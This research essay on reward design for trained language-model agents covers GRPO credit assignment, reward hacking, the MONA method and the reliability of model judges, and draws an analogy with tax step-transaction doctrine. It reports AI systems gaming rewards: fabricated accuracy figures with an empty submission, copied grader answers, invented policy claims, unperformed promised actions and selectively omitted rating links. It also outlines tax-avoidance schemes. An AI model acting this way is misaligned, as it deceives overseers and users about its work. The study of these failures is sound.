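The proof assumes that the algorithm updates the model once for each batch of answers and gives every token equal weight. The implicit step rewards also matter only if answers share openings. Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. They sampled answers in groups of six, and 99.8 per cent of the groups contained some overlap beyond the question itself. The overlap grew as the model's accuracy levelled off.

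This kind of process reward avoids two of the weaknesses in the earlier experiments. It uses real outcomes, so the model has no separate step scorer to exploit. Its boundaries fall where sampled answers diverge, so the model gains nothing by adding headings to the same work.

But the equivalence gives the algorithm no information beyond the outcomes it already had. If GRPO draws six random sequences in the ten-choice task, several will begin with the same choice, but the chance that any of them passes is only about 0.6 per cent. When all six fail, every step gets zero credit, including the shared openings, so the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of choices. Within the part of an answer that no other answer shares, GRPO still gives good and bad steps the same credit. The high figure for overlap also counts groups in which only a few tokens coincide. And the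 step rewards cover more text as the model explores less, because its answers then overlap more.

The estimates are also noisy, since each rests on only a few answers. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between the outcomes of a model's answers on school mathematics problems. By the standard formula, six answers with that correlation give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more answers never raises that figure much above two. This may overstate the problem for GRPO, because answers that a model samples separately from the same opening are independent once the opening is fixed. The correlation may also partly reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

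Sullivan and Koller identified a flaw in the implicit rewards. If one excellent answer shares its opening with two failures, the average reward for that opening can fall below the group's average, so training discourages the opening of the best answer. The effect is three times as large because three answers share the text. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides the credit for each token by the number of answers that share it, which weakens the push against the good opening but does not reverse it.

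They tested the repair on a task with four left-or-right choices. One sequence earned a reward of 1, every other sequence with the same first choice earned -1, and the rest earned 0.7. Models trained with ordinary GRPO had stopped choosing the best sequence by the end of training, even though they found it earlier. Models trained with λ-GRPO chose it about 75 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs.

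On mathematics problems, λ-GRPO had a higher average than ordinary GRPO in three of four comparisons. The best λ-GRPO model averaged 57.4 per cent across five sets of problems, compared with 53.9 per cent under ordinary GRPO, but the margin of error on one of those sets was about nine percentage points. The λ-GRPO models also reached their best accuracy on a separate set in less than half as many training steps. Sullivan and Koller take this as evidence that developers can improve training without a costly PRM. But they compared λ-GRPO only with ordinary GRPO and the untrained models, so it is unknown whether the models would have learned more from accurate labels for each step.

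## What judging by the end result misses

An agent can learn from final results alone, but it may also learn bad habits, because a sound solution and a lucky guess earn the same reward if they reach the same answer.

### Right answers with wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made an early comparison of training methods, using school mathematics problems and a language model with 70 billion parameters. One version of the model learned from its own solutions that ended in the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions that people had written. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, in 23.5 and 22.3 per cent of cases respectively.

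Human raters then checked the working behind correct answers from each version for major mistakes. They found mistakes in 19.8 per cent of the solutions from the version trained on answers, and in 11.4 per cent of those from the version trained on human solutions. The raters often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent figure would fall to 7.9 per cent if it counted only mistakes that both raters saw, and rise to 31.7 per cent if it counted every mistake that either saw.

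Uesato and colleagues got better results from outcome data when they used it indirectly. They trained a reward model to predict at each step whether the final answer would be right, then used its scores both to train the language model and to choose among its solutions. Only 5.5 per cent of the solutions with correct answers then contained a mistake in their reasoning, although the reward model was trained without labels for individual steps. Its scores matched human verdicts on the steps more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from. The researchers warn that this may be specific to their set of problems.

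Newer models still make such mistakes, but most of them do little harm. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (about 16 per cent) contained a false step. In eight of the 24, the model made the error while exploring an idea or corrected it later. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in seven more it was a slip in calculation or algebra that could not change the answer.

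Only two of the 154 correct answers rested on a bad argument. Part of one question was whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does fall, but only because the mute adds mass.

These counts are approximate. Physicists and a pair of AI models reviewed the solutions separately, and when both groups found an error, they named the same step only about half the time. The reviewers also knew the right answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss. But *ReasoningFlow* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Two AI models that analysed reasoning traces each found that nearly 90 per cent of the erroneous steps played no part in the final answer.

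A developer who only wants correct answers can therefore reasonably reply that most wrong steps are harmless, and that penalizing every one might discourage a model from trying out ideas and correcting itself. This reply is weaker when people will use the working, as a student does. It is also weaker when the right answer was a guess, because guessing is less likely to work on the next problem. According to *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), most of the errors in a set of flawed solutions to olympiad problems were logical fallacies or guesses.

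### Completed tasks with broken rules

For an agent that deals with customers, the steps matter even if the result is right. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop and an airline. The benchmark's own score depends on whether the agent achieved the required result. Cao and his co-authors also had GPT-5 read each full transcript alongside the company's written policy and answer six further questions:

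- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it said it had done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

They call a success that fails any of these checks a corrupt success.

| Agent and setting | Tasks completed | Completed and passed all six checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
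|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra checks also changed the ranking. Mistral's model completed more of the shop's tasks than Kimi, but it completed fewer of them properly.

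The last column also counts violations other than forbidden actions. In the airline tests, actions that broke the policy made up 24 to 35 per cent of each model's violations. Many of the others were false statements, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund amount. GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something once the customer had agreed, then never made the tool call. The scoring treats all violations as equally serious, so a misdescribed rule disqualifies a success just as an unauthorised refund does.

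Cao and his co-authors themselves read all 131 corrupt successes that the judge flagged in the airline tests and confirmed between 93.8 and 95.2 per cent of them, depending on the model. They read only flagged cases, so their check does not measure how many violations the judge missed.

Developers could still judge an agent by the end result but check that result more thoroughly, for instance by checking the total refunded. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a case in which a more thorough check caught a fraud. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It invented plausible figures and submitted an empty file in place of the model. The submission passed the automatic checks, but a grader discovered the fraud by recomputing the results on hidden data.

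In the other case, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It came across a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. The submitted records were correct, so even a perfect check of the output would have passed them, and the shortcut was visible only in the history of what the agent had opened.

Removing the opportunity for an exploit sometimes takes less work than reading the log. When Thaman closed off shortcuts, for example by hiding the grader's files, the share of runs with an exploit fell by 5.7 percentage points, or nearly 88 per cent, and the models completed as many tasks as before. But developers can close only the shortcuts they know about, and training may lead models to look for others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, used an exploit in 13.9 per cent of runs, compared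 with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later version in each pair exploited its instructions between 32 and 170 per cent more often. Neither comparison shows that outcome rewards were the cause, because the models in each pair also differed in other parts of their training.

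Excusing a broken rule whenever the customer gets what she was due is a poor general policy. An agent that pays refunds before checking identities will usually pay the right person, but the rule exists to prevent payments to the wrong one. Anthropic's flight-booking test does give the policy some support, because the model served the customer better by using a loophole.

### An early step that prepares a later exploit

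An agent can also exploit its reward through steps that each look acceptable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired, high-return strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that come later, so an early step that earns nothing itself becomes more likely if it makes a later reward easier to get.

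MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, cuts this connection. After each action, an overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens. Training then credits the action with

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

and adds nothing from later steps. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because it looks only one step ahead. The approval is not, because the overseer considers the future. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer when the agent takes it. The approval must not depend on the actual outcome, or the later rewards would flow back to the early step through the overseer.

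Farquhar's group at Google DeepMind tried this on Gemini 1.5 Flash with two-step programming problems. First the model turned a written problem into ten test cases, each with an input and the correct output. A second copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Then the model wrote a program and received a score from 0 to 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score.

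One problem was to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. Suppose the model writes ten tests and every triangle in them has two equal sides. All ten tests are correct, but a program that always answers "True" would pass them. The table compares these tests with a varied set, assuming the model's program would pass six of the varied tests. The scores are illustrative, and the totals leave out discounting.

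| | Varied tests | Tests with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training gives more credit to the uninformative tests because it passes the program's score back to the first step. Under MONA, both sets of tests receive the same credit.

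The experiment went as this arithmetic suggests. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using the same scores. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same output, then programs that did little more than return that output. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward and wrote better programs. Ordinary training also scored each step, so step scores alone did not prevent the exploit.

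The lower reward under MONA didn't matter here, because the extra reward came from easy tests. But the method could lose something valuable when an agent finds a good plan that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have withheld approval, and the program would probably not have learned the move.

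How much performance MONA loses therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar's group proved that the agent would learn the best possible policy if the approval for each action equalled the best return still available after it. Developers rarely know this return, which is also the ideal potential in reward shaping. If the approval instead equals the return a human expert could expect from that point, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

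MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits. In the same experiment, the model could have written a program that recognised each test input and returned a stored answer. MONA removed the reward for avoiding varied tests, but it did not reward writing them because the test scorer ignored coverage.

The researchers could have used a better final check. They had between ten and twenty reliable tests for each problem, and if they had scored the programs with these, the model would have gained nothing by writing easy tests of its own. They held these tests back to imitate tasks so difficult that developers need the agent's help to evaluate its work. Such tasks may have no independent check. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and proposed it for later systems whose plans people may not be able to follow.

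### Joining steps without rewarding the exploit

These results conflict with the earlier remedy for splitting. When developers reward only the joined result, an agent gains nothing from step inflation. But in the programming experiment, joining the two rewards made easy tests worth writing. Approving each step separately removed that incentive but could bring back the older exploits.

Whether it does depends on what the overseer approves. If he scores each step only on whether it contains errors, an empty step such as "Understand pattern" scores as well under MONA as it did in Gao's experiment. Farquhar and colleagues instead describe approval as an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. By that standard an empty step earns nothing, just as it earns nothing under the rule that rewards changes in the chance of success.

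An overseer can catch a refund split into smaller ones only if he can read what the agent has done so far. Developers can choose which steps he reads together separately from which steps training credits together. They can let him read the whole record to detect splitting and still reward each action based only on his approval of that action, so that an early step earns no reward from a later exploit.

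Developers using this combination must still decide what counts as one step. If the model had written its tests and its program in a single reply, one score would have covered both, and MONA would have rewarded the easy tests just as ordinary training did. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough to evaluate accurately. They also describe a version that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, which should make the agent more capable but still allows exploits that take no more than that many steps. Whatever the step size, the agent learns nothing from its results that the overseer did not foresee, so MONA loses the main advantage of outcome rewards.

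Whole-trajectory judgement could in principle avoid both kinds of exploit without that sacrifice. A judge who reads the tests and the program together can see that all ten tests have the same answer, just as he can spot a split refund. The agent could also still use a plan that nobody had foreseen, as long as it looked sound afterwards. But if the judge misses an exploit, training reinforces every step that led to it. The judge therefore has to recognise the exploit, while MONA's overseer only has to judge whether each action looks sensible.

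### How reliable model judges are

Another model will usually judge the whole trajectory, just as one usually scores single steps. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites. For each trajectory, experts had recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same actions.

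None of the judges reached 70 per cent precision, so more than three in ten of the trajectories each judge passed were failures. The websites' rule-based checks had higher precision, at 83.8 per cent, but passed only 55.9 per cent of the real successes. One of these checks required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and would have rejected the same answer in a full sentence.

The judges were much worse at noticing harm along the way. Lù and colleagues tested several versions of one judge, GPT-4o mini, and found that only about 7 per cent of its warnings about side effects were correct. A reward based on those warnings would mostly have punished harmless behaviour. More information did not always help. The same judge was slightly less precise about success when it received a text description of the final page along with the screenshot.

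Judges also treated what the agents wrote as true. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then claimed it had, and the judge accepted the claim. Another was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge recorded a purchase. Most of these judges read the agent's actions and explanations but saw only the last page, so they had little to check the explanations against.

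The judges in that study were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later results are better. The GPT-5 judge in Cao's study was right about more than nine in ten of the corrupt successes it flagged, in conversations of around 23 turns. It had a written policy and specific questions to answer, which probably made its job easier than deciding whether a browsing session had gone well.

Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as judges of the physics solutions and found large differences between them. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions it flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing scores 50 per cent. When the judges were not given the correct answers, they averaged 63.7 per cent. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 84.4 per cent. It caught 73 per cent of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the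 sound ones.

When the judges also received the correct answer, their average score rose to 79.6 per cent because they caught many more of the solutions with wrong answers, which they could do by comparing the last line. They had not become better at reading the argument. They flagged about 44 per cent of the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step, down from about 52 per cent, although 24 solutions are too few to establish a decline. A program that compared only the answers would have scored 88.8 per cent on this collection and missed all 24.

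In a further experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave the judges solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. Fable 5 flagged 19 per cent of these solutions, down from 83 per cent when it had no answer to compare them with. Across seven judges, in 177 cases a judge had earlier found the exact step where the solution went wrong. In 98 of those cases, the judge passed the solution after being told the answer was correct. A judge that believes the result is right may therefore miss a fault it could otherwise find, in which case its judgement of the whole trajectory is partly a judgement of the end result.

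This matters in practice when a judge sees the transcript and is also told that the agent passed its final test. Asking for a verdict on the transcript first does not fully solve the problem. When the judges gave a verdict and then learned the correct answer, they withdrew more of their correct objections to solutions that had reached it than when the researchers simply asked them to reconsider. Hiding the result from the judge and scoring it separately would be safer, though the judge would then lose a useful clue when the result is reliable.

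Judges may do worse in training than in these tests. The physics solutions typically had ten to thirteen numbered steps, far fewer than a long agent run, and no model had learned to deceive the judges. An agent that earns reward by satisfying a judge has a reason to deceive it, as Cheng's model did when it found forms of repetition that the detector missed. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it.

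Even a perfect judge of single trajectories would miss some exploits. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer-service agent had to send each customer a link to rate its work. The agent could raise its average rating by leaving out the link for angry customers. In any one conversation, a missing link looks like an oversight, and the researchers could measure the exploit only by comparing how often the agent omitted the link for angry customers and for friendly ones.

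## Applying the legal tests to an agent's trajectory

A tax scheme and an agent's trajectory are both sequences of steps, and a computer can search for a profitable scheme much as training searches for behaviour that earns reward. Several research groups have built or proposed such searches, mostly to help tax authorities find schemes before taxpayers do.

### Programs that search for tax schemes

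Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, studied schemes in which each transaction looks lawful but the series has no purpose except to reduce tax. They wanted to anticipate new schemes, because promoters adapt when the authorities block an old one. For example, after American auditors changed their methods to catch the BOSS tax shelter, a variant called Son of BOSS escaped detection.

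The test case was a known scheme called iBOB. Mr Jones controls a chain of partnerships, and one of them, NewCo, owns a hotel worth $200. If NewCo sells the hotel, his taxable gain is $79, which is his $198 share of the price minus his $119 share of the basis. To avoid the tax, a family trust that he controls first buys the stake in NewCo from another of his partnerships. The trust pays with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honour, and no tax is due on the note until someone pays it. A tax election then lets the trust raise its share of the hotel's basis to $198. When NewCo sells the hotel to Mr Brown for $200, there is no gain left to tax.

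The program stored each scheme as a list of whole numbers, which a grammar translated into transactions. To choose one of five parties, for example, the program divided the next number by five and used the remainder. A genetic algorithm kept the lists that scored best, combined them and changed some numbers at random. An earlier version, in *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms* (Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2014), ranked schemes by the tax they saved and the penalty they risked.

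Hemberg's group added a second population, of audit score sheets, which evolved against the schemes. Each sheet divided one point among several kinds of suspicious event, such as exchanging property for a promise of later payment. To find a scheme's audit score, s, the program multiplied the points for each kind of event by the number of times it occurred and added up the results. It then rated the scheme by

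deductible loss × (1 − s),

and rated the sheet by the negative of that number. Each additional suspicious event lowers a scheme's rating, so the formula favours schemes that merge or omit such events.

When no sheet could give points for iBOB, the program found the scheme in 34 of 100 runs, and iBOB then spread because nothing counted against it. It did not spread when the sheets could detect it. In a third experiment, every sheet had to give zero points to one kind of event, to represent an auditor with limited resources. Schemes spread quickly if they relied on events that most sheets ignored, the sheets adapted more slowly, and then other schemes took over. The researchers designed this experiment to produce such cycles, and they supplied the parties and assets that iBOB needs. The program therefore rediscovered a known scheme from its parts, in a much simplified tax system.

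A score sheet can also be used to judge events together. For a partnership rule with three warning signs, Hemberg and colleagues describe a sheet with seven rows: one for each sign, one for each pair and one for all three. Such a sheet soon becomes impractical as signs are added, because covering every combination of twelve signs would require 4,095 rows.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022), in *Shelter Check*, proposed a program that would read the tax law itself. Congress, judges and the IRS could use it to check a draft rule before issuing it. One example is a 1974 ruling that gave a company a basis of zero in certain shares. A low basis normally means more tax. But another provision taxed American property held by foreign subsidiaries according to its basis, so the accounting firm PwC combined the two rules to bring foreign cash home untaxed. The IRS revoked the ruling in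 2006.

Checking one new rule against 100,000 existing ones takes 100,000 comparisons, but checking every pair among the existing rules takes almost five billion. One proposed way to search is reinforcement learning. The taxpayer would be the agent, its actions would be legal acts such as forming a subsidiary, and its goal would be to increase its net worth.

In *LegalSim*, Badhe (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents in simulated legal disputes. The agents learned sequences of moves that followed the procedural rules while raising the other side's costs. Their score included credit for raising those costs, which makes the result less surprising than if they had been rewarded only for winning. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with repeated sampling, prompting and evolutionary search as ways to rediscover regulatory loopholes.

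### Language models and whole tax strategies

By 2025 language models could attempt to devise tax strategies from the text of the law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) broke 36 known American tax strategies into 153 steps, an average of about four each. They gave two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the relevant law, the background facts and the goals, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax expert gave the top grade to 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies and seven of Claude's.

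One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. A taxpayer holds the largest share of a fund, which buys two investments, one of which gains what the other loses. The fund sells the losing investment first. Other investors then add money, which reduces the taxpayer's share, and the fund sells the winning investment later in the same tax year. If her share falls from 90 to 30 per cent and each investment moves by $100, she can deduct $90 but owes tax on a gain of only $30.

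The expert's top grade meant that the strategy worked under the authorities in the prompt. A later article, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), called the strategy "probably a loser in court". Both judgments can be right, because a court could apply doctrines that the prompt did not include, such as those for judging a series of steps together.

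The researchers also tested whether newer models could recognise a failed strategy. They replaced one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy no longer achieved its goals. An expert would have rejected all the altered strategies, but Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 of them viable, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 and OpenAI's o3 12. When asked whether the altered strategies were legally correct, all three models rejected every one, but the researchers had revised the altered steps until the models did so.

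Models were also unreliable at grading complete strategies. The rank correlation between their grades and the expert's was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order. When an earlier model, o1, graded attempts to fill in a single missing step, the correlation was 0.89. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think a whole strategy is harder to grade than a step, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because o1 could check each answer against the original step, while new strategies had no reference answer.

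Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, avoided the need for such a judge by comparing plans that did the same business. Their program arranged subsidiaries and licences for a company that sold the same product in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. Every complete plan brought in $1.13 billion in sales, so profits after tax should have been nearly equal, but they fell into distinct groups. Plans in the most profitable group used a Dutch deduction about 2.9 times each on average, compared with at most 0.6 times in the other groups. The deduction was part of the Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich, a well-known scheme that the researchers had chosen as their example.

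Developers could test a reward the same way. If two trajectories do the same work equally well but earn very different rewards, the reward has a loophole.

### One repair in twelve changes

None of these researchers applied the American step-transaction tests to an agent. The application proposed here is an analogy, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for every change to an online shop's software that passes the automatic tests and that a reviewer accepts. The shop shows customers in other time zones the wrong delivery date. One function calculates the date, and ten pages use it. The agent could repair everything in a single change for 1 point, but it submits twelve:

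- Change 1 lets the function receive a time zone, which it ignores.
- Changes 2 to 11 make each of the ten pages send the customer's time zone.
- Change 12 makes the function use it.

Only the last change corrects the dates, but the earlier ones don't break anything, so the reviewer accepts them all and the agent gets 12 points. If the developers score the series as one change, the agent gets 1 point.

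Splitting a repair like this can be good practice, because small changes are easier to review and undo. The developers therefore need a test that removes the extra reward without penalising sound incremental work.

### A plan fixed before the first change

A court applying the binding-commitment test looks for an obligation to take the later steps. An agent doesn't sign contracts, but it may write a plan that can stand in for one. The developers could save any plan the agent wrote before change 1, have a program match each later change to an item in it, and join the changes that match. If the plan lists all twelve changes, the agent earns 1 point.

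If an agent starts with a list of twelve unrelated faults and repairs each in its own change, this test would wrongly treat the repairs as one action because the agent planned them all in advance. The agent would then earn 1 point for twelve useful pieces of work.

The test would miss an agent that divides the delivery-date repair without writing a plan. Training would make such agents more common, because the same twelve changes earn 12 points without a plan and 1 point with one. The developers would also lose the written plans, which help them supervise the agent.

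The developers could also rerun the agent 100 times from the project's state after change 1, a test that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. If the agent completed the other eleven changes in 97 of those runs, those changes were practically certain to follow, which is close to the British standard in *Craven v. White*. But a reliable agent with twelve unrelated faults to repair would get a similar result. An agent could also learn to abandon a repair now and then, which would create an artificial risk like the one the Lords disregarded in *Scottish Provident*.

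### Removing the later changes

For the interdependence test, the developers would remove the later changes and check whether the earlier ones are still worth anything. Let V(k) be the share of test customers who see the right delivery date after the first k changes because of the agent's work. In the example,

V(1) = V(2) = … = V(11) = 0, and V(12) = 1.

The first eleven changes are fruitless without the twelfth, so the developers treat all twelve as one change and award 1 point. They need to run their own hidden tests at each stage, but they don't need to know what the agent planned.

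This test can wrongly join work that someone has divided for safety. Suppose an agent moves customers' addresses to a new database by creating the database, copying the addresses, checking the copies and then switching over. The first three stages are useless to customers if the agent stops there, but they let it catch an error before anyone is affected. If the developers join the stages, the agent gets no more reward than it would for moving everything at once, and with a discount factor below 1 it would get less.

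The test would miss an agent that repairs the delivery dates one country at a time. If the shop serves twelve countries with equal numbers of customers, V rises by one twelfth with each change. Each change keeps its value even if the later ones never happen, so the developers treat the changes as separate and award 12 points for the same repair.

The error comes from turning a question of degree into a yes or no. The developers could instead pay for the increase in value, so that change k earns

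V(k) − V(k−1).

The country-by-country repair then earns twelve rewards of one twelfth, while the original version earns 0 for each of the first eleven changes and 1 for the last. The total is 1 in both cases. This is a potential-based reward in which the potential is the value of the work so far, so the developers no longer have to decide which changes belong together.

They do have to measure the value. V should include anything else that matters, such as the risk of losing addresses during the move, and an agent can exploit whatever it leaves out. Rewarding the agent for value after the event also lets later rewards reinforce earlier steps, which MONA was designed to prevent.

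### Inferring the goal

The end-result test depends on what the parties intended from the outset. Developers could investigate an agent's intent by removing its goal. After change 4, they could tell the agent that the shop no longer delivers abroad, so the dates don't matter. If the agent drops the other eight changes, those changes were probably part of the same repair.

Developers could learn how much weight to give this evidence by running trials with tasks they set. Suppose agents stop in 90 per cent of trials where the remaining changes belong to the cancelled repair, and in 20 per cent of trials where the changes are separate jobs. Seeing the agent stop then multiplies the odds of a single repair by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, the probability of a single repair rises from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent.

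The result depends on how broadly the developers describe the goal. If the goal is to make payment reliable, the repairs of twelve unrelated faults on the payment page all serve it, and an agent might drop every remaining repair if the shop decided to replace the page. The test would then treat twelve sound, separate repairs as a single action. US courts have the same difficulty with ordinary business deals.

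The test would not cover an agent that acquires its goal gradually. The agent might repair the dates for French customers because one of them complained, then decide to do the same for Germany, and so on for twelve countries. It did not intend the whole series at the outset, so its changes would count as separate steps, as they did in *Penrod*.

The table shows what the agent would earn under each rule. If its actions were not joined, it would earn 12 points in every row. The last row applies if each separate repair is worth 1 point.

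| Work done in twelve changes | Written plan | Later changes removed | Inferred goal | Increase in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery-date repair, with a plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same repair, without a written plan | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One country at a time, each decided after the last | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Twelve unrelated faults from a list | 1 | 12 | 1 or 12, depending on how broadly the developers describe the goal | 12 |

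Rewarding the increase in value gives the intended result in every row, but the example makes this easy by assuming the developers know what each repair is worth.

### Scoring the work that was done

Once the developers have joined the twelve changes, they still have to decide what the changes did as a whole. Ordinary version-control software can compare the project before change 1 with the project after change 12. If change 3 added a temporary file and change 9 deleted it, the file doesn't appear in the comparison. The Tenth Circuit similarly ignored the assets that Associated Wholesale Grocers gave up and then got back.

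Suppose a reviewer believes that the agent could have corrected the dates by changing one setting. The developers might want to score the agent as if it had done so and deduct points for the rest of its work. The US Tax Court refused to tax Esmark on steps it had never taken, and similar reasons apply here. Nobody has tested the setting, which might fail when the clocks change. The agent may also have written useful tests that the imagined route would leave out. If the developers want to discourage wasted effort, they can deduct points for the computing time the agent actually used.

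A shorter route can still be useful for comparison if it reaches the same final state. Fratrič and colleagues proved that the shortest route to a company's final structure is the most profitable if profit after tax depends only on that structure and the cost of reaching it is proportional to the number of steps. They use this result to remove unnecessary steps from a plan and reveal the underlying scheme. They note that taxpayers add such steps to avoid detection. The theorem doesn't apply when the route itself matters. Penalizing each step would also make the agent's safer way of moving the addresses look wasteful.

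Comparing only the first and last versions of the project can hide misconduct. If the agent switched off a security check in change 3 and restored it in change 9, the comparison would not reveal it. The developers can pay for the net result, but someone still has to review the changes in order. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of monitoring sequences of an agent's actions.

### Where the analogy fails

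A court can examine only what actually happened. The Seventh Circuit could not find out what the Garb-Stern group would have done if McDonald's had refused to register the group's shares, so it relied on the group's conduct in the negotiations. Developers can restore the project to an earlier state and rerun the agent to see what it does. Doing this for every repair takes a lot of computing, since 20 reruns after each of the first eleven changes would take 220 partial runs, but developers could check a sample instead. They cannot rerun an episode in which the agent has emailed a real customer or made a payment unless they have a realistic simulation.

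Developers can also change what counts as a step, whereas a court has to work with Congress's definitions of taxable events. A developer who dislikes the result of rewarding an agent for each change can reward it for each customer complaint resolved instead. This makes the developer more like Parliament, which wrote the rule for linked purchases into the stamp duty law, than like a judge. The *Shelter Check* proposal fits this role because it would let legislators find a loophole before anyone used it. But a new unit can create a new way to split, since an agent that can file complaints itself could divide one fault into twelve complaints.

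Intention is harder to establish for a model than for a taxpayer. The court in *Penrod* could check Jack Penrod's testimony against his finances. A model's written reasoning is also evidence, but it may leave out what caused the behaviour. If thousands of earlier episodes rewarded small changes, the agent may divide every repair out of habit, with no sign of a plan in the current episode. Calling the repair the agent's goal then means only that the agent would act differently if the repair no longer mattered. Rerunning the agent can test that prediction, but it cannot show that the agent meant to collect extra points. Rewarding the increase in value avoids the need to establish intention, much as the Supreme Court set motive aside in *Gregory*.

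Grossberg quotes a 2015 Tax Court opinion that defends clear written rules partly because they let taxpayers know in advance how a transaction will be taxed. Advance notice matters much less for an agent in training because it has no taxes to plan for, so developers can treat its separate changes as one whole afterward without being unfair to it.

But the agent learns only from the score. Suppose it attempts the delivery-date repair eight times, making one change in four attempts and twelve in the other four. If each change earns one point, the average reward is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 5.5, so GRPO gives the twelve-change attempts a credit of +1 and the single-change attempts −1. If the developers join the changes in each attempt and score them as one, every attempt earns one point and every credit is zero. Joining therefore stops training from reinforcing the habit of splitting,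 but it doesn't remove the habit if the agent already has it. To remove it, the developers would have to penalize splitting, which could also discourage the safe, gradual way of moving the addresses.

An agent can find a gap in the rules without an explanation. The schemes in Hemberg's experiments received only a rating, yet they moved to whatever the score sheets left out. A language model that can read the rules can also look for a gap before it takes the first step. The model that devised the fund strategy worked from the text of the tax law, and the researchers had not trained it on the tax its strategies saved.
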